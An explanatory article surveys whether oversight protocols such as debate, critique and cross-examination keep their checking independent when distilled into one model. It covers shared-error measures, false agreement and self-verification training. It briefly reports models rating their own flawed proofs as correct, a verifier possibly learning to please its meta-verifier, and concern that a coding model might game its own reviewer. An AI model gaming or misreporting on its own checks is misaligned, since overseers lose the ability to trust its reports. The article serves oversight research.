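# Does checking stay independent when an oversight protocol is distilled into one model?

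## Oversight protocols and what it means to distil them

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which one party checks another's output for errors. In AI, the parties are mostly language models. A solver produces an answer, a critic or opponent looks for faults in it, and a judge, human or machine, decides whether to accept it. Critique, debate and cross-examination are three such protocols. Each needs several model runs for every answer, so developers have begun to train single models to reproduce the whole group's work in one run, which they call distillation. This saves a great deal of computing, but it puts the solver and the checker in the same network, and it is an open question whether that checker still catches the errors a separate one would.

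### Why one model checks another

Companies shape the behaviour of language models largely through human ratings. People compare outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that such methods depend on people judging the outputs accurately. If raters overlook a flaw, training rewards it. A model can then learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are wrong in systematic ways, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes. This risk grows as models become more capable. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues warn that once AI systems match or exceed human abilities on a wide range of tasks, people may no longer be able to judge their actions efficiently.

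Volume is a plainer reason. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding system Codex. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

A second model helps because it is often easier to find a fault than to avoid one, and easier still to confirm a fault someone else has found. A lawyer might need weeks to vet a contract of several thousand pages, but only minutes to judge one clause that a critic has singled out. Researchers call methods that extend human judgement in this way scalable oversight. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a critic model called CriticGPT found substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors paid for code review. The inserted bugs were known in advance, which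 makes the comparison easy to score, but they may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself.

### Three protocols and one wrong sum

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a school arithmetic problem simple enough to follow through all three protocols. Cindy has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue eggs as green, one fewer pink egg than blue, and a third as many yellow eggs as pink. She therefore has 5 green, 10 blue, 9 pink and 3 yellow eggs, 27 in total. Suppose a solver works out all four numbers correctly but leaves the yellow eggs out of the addition and answers 24.

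In critique, a second model reads the finished solution and lists what is wrong with it. A good critic would write that the last line adds three colours while the problem has four. The judge can then check one line instead of the whole solution, but still has to decide whether the criticism is right, since critics also invent faults. People working with CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and imaginary bugs than the model did alone.

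Debate gives the critic an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a version in which two models see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the side that gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In the egg problem, one debater defends 24 and the other 27. The debater for 27 points to the missing yellow eggs. The debater for 24 might reply that the yellow eggs are a third of the pink ones and so are already in the total. The debater for 27 then quotes the problem, which gives a third *as many* yellow eggs as pink, a separate group. The judge now has to read only that phrase. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they leave the question of where that claim holds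 to experiment.

*MADA-RL* (2026) uses the word debate more loosely, for several model instances that show one another their answers and revise them over a few rounds, without a judge who picks a winner. AgentArk distils this kind of debate. Several solvers would each do the egg sum, read one another's work and, with luck, settle on 27. But if they had all forgotten the yellow eggs, none would be assigned to defend a different total.

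*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tests cross-examination, in which an examiner model questions an examinee model about a claim. The examiner asks a first set of questions, follows up for at most five turns, and then rules the claim correct or incorrect. It can do this without having the right answer, because a false claim tends to conflict with other things the examinee will state. The egg solver might be asked how many yellow eggs there are, whether they count towards the total, and how many green, blue and pink eggs there are altogether. The answers 3, yes and 24 would contradict a total of 24, since they imply 27. In tests on factual questions with ChatGPT, GPT-3 and LLaMA, all old models by now, the method caught over 70% of the false claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false.

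In a stricter form used by debate researchers, a debater may question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later argument, so the copy cannot fit its answer to it. This works only if someone can keep the rest of the argument from the copy, but a model that plays every part in one run has all of the earlier argument in its context.

### What a student model learns from

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines distillation as collecting a teacher's outputs and training a student to mimic them. The teacher is usually one large model. When developers distil an oversight protocol, the teacher is the whole group of agents, and the student is a distilled checker, a single network that does both the work and the checking. The alternative is separate-agent oversight, in which distinct model instances play the roles. These instances may or may not share weights, the numbers that training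 adjusts and that determine how a model behaves.

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues noted that nobody has to run the debate after training, since an agent can simply state its answer. The training signal there came from a judge outside the model, whereas in distillation the student learns from a record of what the protocol produced. What the student can learn depends on which part of that record developers use.

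Luo and colleagues made their record by having five instances of the same model discuss each problem for up to three rounds. They kept only reasoning whose final answer matched an answer key, and gave priority to cases in which an agent made an error and then corrected it after criticism.

Final answers give the student the least to learn from. For the egg sum, the student would see only the problem and the number 27, with no sign of any checking. Luo and colleagues trained models this way on answers taken straight from the key, and it often made their arithmetic worse. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 88% to 81% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, after training on that set's answers.

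Written transcripts give the student more to learn from. Training raises the probability that the student assigns to each next token of the recorded reasoning, including mistakes, objections and corrections. For example, the student might see the total of 24, a remark about the yellow eggs, and then the corrected total of 27. It can learn from this what objections look like and where they tend to occur. But the answer-key filter removes reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, so the student sees wrong totals only where someone corrected them.

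Developers can also reward the student for each step. A scoring model, known as a process reward model, estimates whether each line of reasoning is correct. The student then writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Attempt *i*, with score *R<sub>i</sub>*, gets the weight

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the mean score of the group and *σ* its standard deviation. If three attempts reach 27 and score 0.9 each, while one forgets the yellow eggs and scores 0.5, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.17. The good attempts get a weight of about +0.58 and the faulty one −1.73, so training makes the faulty one less likely. Everything here hangs on the scorer. Luo and colleagues start it from the student's own weights and train it to favour steps that agree with the consensus of the debate.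 A mistaken step could therefore earn a high score if the agents shared the mistake and still reached the right answer.

Distillation is meant to save computation and time. A debate among five agents over three rounds, plus a final run to sum up, takes up to 16 model runs for a single answer, while the distilled model needs one. From the second round on, each agent also reads all the others' solutions, so five agents read 20 solutions per round in total and ten agents read 90. The rounds must also run in sequence, so extra machines cannot remove the delay. Distillation only has to be done once. For a student with 8 billion weights, Luo and colleagues report that the simplest transcript training took about 6 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and that training with step rewards took about 20 hours on eight, not counting the debates that supply the data.

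Distillation saves less where checking already takes little compute. Trębacz and colleagues found that the Codex reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code.

### The ladder of separation

There are several arrangements between two unrelated models and one model that answers in a single run. They differ in how much the solver and the checker share. From most separate to least, they are:

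1. Different model families. The solver and the checker grow out of different base models, usually from different developers.
2. Separately trained copies. Both start from one base model, and developers then train one copy to solve and another to criticise.
3. One set of weights in two contexts. The same model runs twice under different instructions. A context is the text that a model has before it during a run.
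4. One context with written roles. A single run writes the solver's part, the critic's part and the verdict in turn, and each part follows from everything above it.
5. One context with no visible roles. A single run gives an answer, and any checking that takes place has no marked place in the text.

When the same weights produce and check the work in separate contexts, much of the checker's independence depends on what it reads. A checker in a fresh context sees the finished work but not the reasoning that produced it, so a persuasive error in that reasoning cannot mislead it. In the looser kind of debate, the agents work separately in the first round but read one another's reasoning from the second round on.

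Much of what is called multi-agent oversight already uses a single set of weights. This is true of the main AgentArk experiments, and the Codex generator and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Cohen and colleagues note that their examiner and examinee can also be one model with two prompts. Because the weights are already shared, distilling such a system merges only the two contexts. That may still weaken the checking. When ChatGPT played both parts in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, simply asking "are you sure?" caught between 18% and 36% of its false claims, depending on the set of questions, far fewer than cross-examination did. The second context can't explain all of that difference, because cross-examination also asked many more questions.

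Models can develop something like an internal debate without anyone distilling a protocol into them. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason at length before it answers, with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base. On 8,262 problems, after allowing for the length of the reasoning, R1 was about 34 percentage points more likely to pose and answer its own questions and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. In a separate experiment, small base models developed such habits when training rewarded only right answers and correct formatting, so the habits can appear because they help accuracy. However, another language model identified these behaviours from the wording, and two voices that disagree in wording may still overlook the same error.

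### Accuracy and independence

The egg sum shows how little a reader can tell from the text alone. In the debate that Luo and colleagues print, all five agents reach 27 by the same four steps and none objects. The undistilled single model also gets 27, but then writes that the answer is 24 and rechecks the same line over and over. The distilled model sets out the four steps, answers 27, repeats the sum and writes that the reasoning is correct. This is plainly an improvement, but the second pass only repeats a correct sum, so it does not show whether the distilled model would have noticed if the first pass had left out a colour.

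Test scores can hide the same thing. Take 1,000 questions and three imaginary systems, where the miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts:

| System | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate solver and checker | 200 | 50 | 80% | 25% |
| Merged model, checking intact | 100 | 25 | 90% | 25% |
| Merged model, checking weakened | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |

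Both merged models solve more problems than the separate solver, and they are equally accurate. But the one with weakened checking lets through 90 wrong answers, compared with 50 for the separate solver and checker, so its user gets better answers on average but less warning about the wrong ones.

A high miss rate may also mean only that the checker is weak. Independence depends on whether the errors it misses are the ones the solver tends to make. A modest checker that fails on different items from the solver can be more useful than a strong one that fails on the same items. This is why research on combining human and machine judgement, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* summarises it, puts much weight on differences between their errors. For distillation, the question is whether a distilled checker still rejects the wrong answers that a separate checker of similar ability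 would reject, even when the distilled checker wrote them itself.

Few published figures bear directly on whether checking stays independent. AgentArk mainly measures accuracy. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that Codex is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement" of this. Instead, they measure how often a review comment leads the author to change the code, which happens 46% of the time for changes Codex wrote and 53% for changes people wrote. They interpret this as evidence that the reviewer remains about as effective on the model's own work. But the measure covers only comments the reviewer made, so it excludes bugs that both the generator and the reviewer overlook.

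Because there is so little direct evidence, three views remain open. The first is that checking is a skill that a single model can learn and keep like any other. The second is that shared weights or a shared context give solver and checker the same blind spots, so the merged model fails to catch its own errors. The third is that separate models were never very independent, because they were trained on much the same text, so merging them loses less independence than it appears to.

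## How to measure whether two checkers fail together

The three views disagree about how much a checker's errors overlap with the solver's, so testing them requires a measure of that overlap. How often two models agree is a poor measure, since high agreement may only reflect high accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right only half the time, that falls to 25%.

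Agreement also can't show that an answer is correct. If two experts disagree, at least one has made a mistake. But if they agree on everything, they may be right every time or wrong every time, as Corrada-Emmanuel explains in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025).

### False agreement and coverage

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) looks only at false claims and counts how often two models both accept one, which it calls false agreement. False agreement matters for oversight because neither model objects, so nobody has a reason to check the claim again.

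Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the error rates of two checkers, here the share of false claims that each accepts, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. To find the rate of false agreement, write down a 1 each time a checker accepts a false claim and a 0 each time it rejects one. The average of each checker's list is its error rate. If you multiply the two lists item by item, the product is 1 only where both checkers accepted, so the average of the products is the false-agreement rate, *FA*. The covariance of the two lists is then *FA* − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a list of ones and zeros with average *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

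*FA* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *r* · √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) · √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap that comes from correlated errors.

False agreement can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because the checkers can't jointly accept more false claims than the better one accepts by itself. There is sometimes a lower limit too. Two checkers that each accept 60% of false claims must overlap on at least 20% of them. Comparing false agreement with its upper limit gives the coverage,

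*C* = 1 − *FA* / min(*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>),

which is the share of the more accurate checker's errors that the other one exposes by disagreeing.

Suppose both checkers have an error rate of 10%. Each standard deviation is then 0.3, and the formula shrinks to *FA* = 0.01 + 0.09*r*. For 1,000 false claims:

| Error correlation | False claims both accept | False agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
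| 0 | 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9.1% | 9% |

Each checker accepts 100 false claims in every row, so their individual scores stay the same. But at a correlation of 0.9, the second checker catches very few of the first one's mistakes.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the correlation between two equally accurate checkers as the share of verdicts that one would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap, if it decided the rest independently. If each checker is wrong 10% of the time and one copies half its verdicts, both are wrong on 10% of the copied half and 1% of the other half, which averages to the 5.5% in the table.

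This reading fails when the error rates differ. If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, the correlation can't go above about 0.69. At that value, the weaker checker makes every error the better one makes, so coverage is zero. With two 10% checkers, the same correlation would give 28% coverage. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of the highest value possible at the given error rates.

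### Estimating the correlation

With an answer key, the calculation is simple. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) turns each model's verdicts into a list of ones and zeros marking its errors, then computes the correlation between each pair of lists. For binary data like this, the correlation is called the phi coefficient.

The estimate is noisy, though. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider for models that were almost always right. For two checkers with 10% error rates, an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 means coverage could be anywhere from 54% down to 36%. A comparison on a few hundred questions can distinguish near-independence from near-copying, but can't make much finer distinctions.

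Some questions are also harder for everybody, which makes errors coincide even if the models have nothing else in common. Kohli tests for this with items labelled by 100 people, using their disagreement as a measure of difficulty. He sorts the items into groups of similar difficulty and shuffles each model's errors within each group. Any correlation that remains comes from difficulty. For his nine models this was 0.06, out of a measured average of 0.39. However, the items people find ambiguous may not be the ones language models find hard, so the test could miss some of the difficulty that the models share.

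### A better checker or a more independent one

Because the formula for false agreement has two terms, a more accurate second checker can leave fewer missed errors than an independent one. Suppose the first checker accepts 10% of false claims. If the second accepts 5% and has an error correlation of 0.3 with the first, both checkers accept about 2.5% of false claims. If the second accepts 30% and its errors are uncorrelated with the first's, both accept 3%. The more accurate checker is the better choice until its correlation reaches about 0.38.

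Coverage would give the opposite ranking here, 51% for the accurate candidate and 70% for the independent one, because it is relative to the better checker in each pair. In the accurate candidate's pair, the better checker is the candidate itself, which has few errors to expose. So false agreement is the figure to use when choosing between checkers, and coverage only describes how well the two checkers in a given pair complement each other.

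*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) draws a similar distinction for programs that vote on an answer. A set of strong but highly correlated programs can be very reliable and still gain little from voting.

Splitting false agreement into a chance term and a correlation term also shows where an improvement comes from. Gorbett and colleagues compared the yes-or-no answers of 15 open models with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activations. After they adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for one type of probe. The chance term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors overall, and those errors were no more independent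 than the errors in the answers. A distilled checker could likewise share fewer errors with another checker without becoming more independent of it.

In tests of real panels of judges, the trade-off between accuracy and low correlation went both ways. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and took a majority vote. One panel had three frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were accurate but strongly correlated. The other was a mixed panel of eleven, whose members were weaker on average but far less correlated. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, the frontier panel scored 93.3% and the mixed panel 91.5%. On 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier models had much less of an advantage, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the frontier panel 68.0%. Neither result is firm, because each gap amounts to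 ten pairs or fewer.

### When the solver chooses the errors

Gorbett and colleagues gave their models fixed claims that none of the models had written. In an oversight protocol, the checker reads what the solver writes, so every wrong answer the checker sees is a mistake the solver has already made.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much this selection matters. The checker accepts a share *FA*/*p*<sub>1</sub> of the false claims that the solver itself would accept. If both error rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the checker misses 55% of those claims, compared with 10% of false claims in general. It could miss even more of the errors in the solver's actual outputs, since a solver usually supplies reasoning that makes its error look plausible. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more in this setting, but they did not test it.

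If a sample contains only items the solver got wrong, the correlation between the solver's and checker's errors can't be calculated, because the solver's result never varies. The checker's miss rate can still be measured. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that it has to be measured on the solver's own errors, since a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still overlook the kind the solver tends to make.

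The same selection weakens repeated checks. Suppose a checker catches 70 of 100 wrong answers. If it has the same 30% chance of missing every error each time, a second check leaves only 9. But if it always misses the same 30 errors, a second check catches nothing new. Han describes the cases in between by how much errors vary in difficulty for the checker. A correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer leaves about 15 errors after the second check. The false-agreement formula gives the same result for two error rates of 30%.

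The gap between independent and correlated checks widens with more checks. If half the answers are right to begin with, five independent checks would leave 0.2% of the accepted answers wrong, while five checks with a correlation of 0.3 would leave 4.7% wrong. These figures come from a model of the process that assumes the checker never rejects a right answer.

A checker may miss a solver's errors because they are hard to see, so a high miss rate doesn't prove that the two share a blind spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and checkers, and found that stronger solvers' mistakes were harder to detect. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) gave one checker, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, grade-school maths solutions from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Its miss rate rose from 12%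 for the smallest solver to 55% for one with 14 billion weights. The solvers and the checker came from different companies, so shared weights can't explain the rise.

This makes some results about self-checking hard to interpret. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own solutions. But it was also one of the stronger models in the test, and all three checkers examined found errors more easily in the weakest model's work. A comparison before and after distillation has the same problem if distillation also improves the solver.

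Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, designed a way around this problem. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and the researchers saved the wrong answers. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. This let the researchers separate the effect of judging one's own error from the checker's general leniency and the difficulty of spotting the error. After adjusting for both, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when it was the checker's own. A checker that accepts half of comparable errors from other models would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

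The same design works for distillation if the distilled checker and a separate one both judge the same saved errors from several solvers, including the distilled model itself. A general loss of skill will make the distilled checker do worse than the separate one on every solver's errors, while a loss of independence will make it do worse mainly on the distilled model's own errors.

### Miss rate and verifier gain

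The miss rate covers only wrong answers, so a useless checker that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. A checker that accepts answers at random has a gain of zero.

Here are three invented cases with 1,000 answers each:

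| Solver and checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Miss rate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker solver, ordinary checker | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 20% | 91.3% | 21.3 points |
| Weaker solver, strict checker | 300 of 700 | 15 of 300 | 5% | 95.2% | 25.2 points |
| Stronger solver, ordinary checker | 810 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 97.6% | 7.6 points |

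The strict checker has the highest gain, but it rejects 400 right answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. If the solver can easily try again until the checker accepts an answer, the main drawback is the extra computing time. Lu and colleagues intended the measure for this use. In tests on 144 pairs of solver and checker, the gain predicted how much such retries improved accuracy, and it did so better with ten attempts than with three.

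The ordinary checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones from both solvers. Its gain still drops from 21.3 points with the weaker solver to 7.6 with the stronger one, because the stronger solver makes fewer errors for it to remove. Distillation can reduce the gain in the same way, so a smaller gain after distillation is not by itself evidence of weaker checking.

Zhou and colleagues define the gain slightly differently. They calculate the accuracy of the accepted answers for each problem and then average over problems, whereas Lu and colleagues pool the answers from all problems. Pooling gives more weight to problems on which the checker accepts many attempts, often the easy ones, so the two versions can give different values on the same data.

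Both measures require a way of telling which answers are right that doesn't rely on the checker's own verdicts. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on corrections of the answers its checker had rejected. The error rate among delivered answers stayed at about 3% according to the checker's verdicts, but was between 14% and 32% when measured against the answer key.

### Shared errors without an answer key

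Disagreement between two judges can prove that one has made an error, even if the right answer is unknown. If they mark the same 100 answers right or wrong and disagree on 20, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them, so at least one made 10 or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build alarms that never go off falsely. But two judges that always make the same mistakes never disagree, so they will not trigger the alarms.

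Gorbett and colleagues catch part of what such alarms miss by pairing each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, if the claim is that 61 is below 72, its complement is that 61 is above 72. Each checker judges the two statements separately. If both checkers accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement must be at least that high.

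Suppose that in 10 of 100 such pairs, both checkers accept the false statement. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, and in the other 4, both reject it. False agreement is then 10%, but the floor is only 6%. Gorbett and colleagues call the other 4 shared flips. In a shared flip, both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks the same as judging the pair correctly if there is no answer key. If only one checker contradicts itself, that proves an error by that checker but not a shared error.

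The verdicts also can't show that false agreement is low. Suppose both checkers get the other 90 pairs right, so they accept at least one statement in common on all 100 pairs. If someone swapped which statement was true in those 90, every verdict would stay the same, but false agreement would be 100%. The verdicts alone are compatible with false agreement anywhere from 6% to 100%.

In the egg problem from earlier, a solver and a checker that both forget the yellow eggs would accept "Cindy has 24 eggs" and reject "Cindy does not have 24 eggs". Neither contradicts itself, so a test for contradictions would miss their shared mistake. Repeating a question can also miss errors, because a model may give the same wrong answer each time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested two families of frontier models on financial questions and found that 60% of their wrong answers were highly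 consistent.

The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends heavily on the checkers. For the models' plain yes-or-no answers, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset. But many of these models tend to answer yes, and a model that always answers yes contradicts itself on every pair. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this tendency, the range fell to 30–78%. For one type of probe trained on both statements of each pair, the floor accounted for only 5% of the false agreement on a set of reading questions, and shared flips accounted for 73%.

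The two statements in each pair must also contradict each other. "The total is at least 27" and "the total is at most 27" look like opposites, but both are true for the egg problem, where the total is 27. Two checkers that correctly accepted both would seem to share an error. Gorbett and colleagues took their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, but a developer checking new outputs would have to generate pairs and would probably get some wrong.

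A low floor is especially hard to interpret for a distilled checker, because training on polished transcripts might teach the model to contradict itself less often without making it more accurate. Its shared errors would then become shared flips, and the floor would fall while false agreement stayed the same. To rule this out, a developer needs an external anchor, which is evidence of correctness that doesn't come from the model being trained, such as an answer key kept out of training.

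## The view that one model can keep the checking

Solving a problem and checking a solution draw on much the same knowledge. To notice that the egg total leaves out a colour, a model has to read the problem and do the same sums it would do to reach 27 itself. The same weights can also write a proof in one run and, given different instructions, look for gaps in it in the next. If a model is bad at finding faults in its own work, the cause may be that its training never rewarded it for doing so. Training on final answers rewards right answers and gives no credit to a model for admitting that its answer is wrong. On this view, a merged model will keep the ability to check if developers reward it.

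### Training a model to mark its own proofs

The fullest attempt to teach this skill came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained an open model to write and judge mathematical proofs. Proofs are a demanding test because they often have no final answer to compare with a key, and one false step can invalidate a long argument. Models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

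The researchers first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. The verifier read a problem and a proof, listed any faults and gave a score *s*′. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score, so it earned the full point for matching them.

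Under this reward, a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that the proof didn't have. The researchers therefore asked experts to rate the verifier's reports as well, and used those ratings to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained with the meta-verifier's ratings, the rise may partly show that it had learned to satisfy the meta-verifier.

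Other models also reach right verdicts for wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares models' reports on proofs with experts' notes. If a rejection counts only when the model's reasons hold up, the share of invalid proofs that models correctly reject falls by 12 percentage points on average. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejects only 56% of them by this standard.

DeepSeek's proof generator started from the verifier's weights, with the verifier's score for each proof as its reward. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even where the external verifier easily found flaws. It could still improve a proof if the verifier's criticism pointed to the flaw. Because it started as a trained verifier, the generator probably could find such flaws at first. Training on proofs may have eroded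 that ability, or the model may judge a proof less strictly when it has just written it. The researchers did not test which explanation is right.

Instead, they changed the reward. The generator now had to follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, ending in a score *s*′ for its own work. Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. For a response in the right format, the reward was

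*R* = 0.76 *s* + 0.24 (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) *m*.

If the assessment itself gets full marks (*m* = 1), the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that rates a worthless proof as correct gets no reward, while one that rates it as worthless gets a reward of 0.24. A correct proof earns far more, so the generator does best by finding and fixing faults before it answers.

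The formula gives little credit for expressing doubt. If a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed, the generator's expected reward is higher for claiming a 1 than for claiming 0.5. A bigger concern for independence is that *s* is only the verifier's verdict. If the verifier misses a fatal error, the generator earns the full point for missing it too, and loses 0.24 for rejecting the proof. So the reward can train a model to check as well as its verifier does, but it also trains the model to miss the same errors.

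### What the contest results can show

For the hardest problems, the finished generator both wrote and checked the proofs. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem, assessed each proof 64 times, and used the criticisms to revise the most promising ones. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts then marked the proofs it had scored highest. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six from a Chinese olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90.

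For the problems the generator solved fully, its proofs had passed all 64 checks. For the others, Shao and colleagues report that the generator typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. This supports the view that a model can learn to check itself, but only four problems in the three contests were not fully solved. The search also assessed each proof separately from writing it, so it tested one set of weights in two contexts.

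Less evidence supports assessments that the model writes straight after the proof, in the same context. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, the generator wrote a proof with a self-assessment and revised both up to seven times. The proofs it rated highest scored clearly better than its average proof. But the final verifier supplied these scores, and the generator's training had rewarded it for agreeing with such a verifier. The result therefore shows that the generator had learned the verifier's standards, but it doesn't show how often both were wrong.

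Much of the checking also stayed outside the generator during training. Experts supplied the first labels for both the proofs and the verifier's reports. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them. The verifier examined each new proof many times, the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported, and a proof counted as correct only if no fault was confirmed. This procedure still depended on what both models had learned from the experts. The verifier was also separate from the generator it trained, which gives some protection against the collapse that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found when a model's own verdicts served as its reward.

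It is also unclear how much the reward for self-assessment contributed to the contest results. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely followed DeepSeek's reward when they trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. Three versions of the model shared the writing, checking and revising. The system still won gold at the 2026 IMO with 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed.

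The system earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own checkers gave the two failed proofs about four points in total, and a separate panel of models that graded them later gave a similar total. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. The blind spot was small here, since the checkers still graded both proofs well below full marks.

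### Rewarding only the checking

If solving and checking share knowledge, practice in one should help with the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained two copies each of small open Qwen2.5 models, in three sizes, on the same maths problems. One copy earned rewards for right answers. The other also wrote answers, but earned rewards only for correctly judging whether they were right.

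An answer key supplied the correct verdicts. The researchers gave the second copy equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge, and left out problems on which every attempt had failed. They then tested solving on six sets of maths problems, and tested checking on solutions that another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had written:

| Model size | Rewarded for | Problems solved | Tokens per solution | Correct verdicts |
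|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion weights | Checking | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion weights | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3 billion weights | Checking | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion weights | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion weights | Checking | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

The models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and used far fewer tokens. Training on solving left the smallest model's verdicts almost unchanged and made the middle one's nearly 5 points worse. In the largest model, it improved checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training on checking. Chen and colleagues stress that solving practice doesn't teach a model to check, but their results suggest that this may hold only for very small models. They did not test models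 larger than these three.

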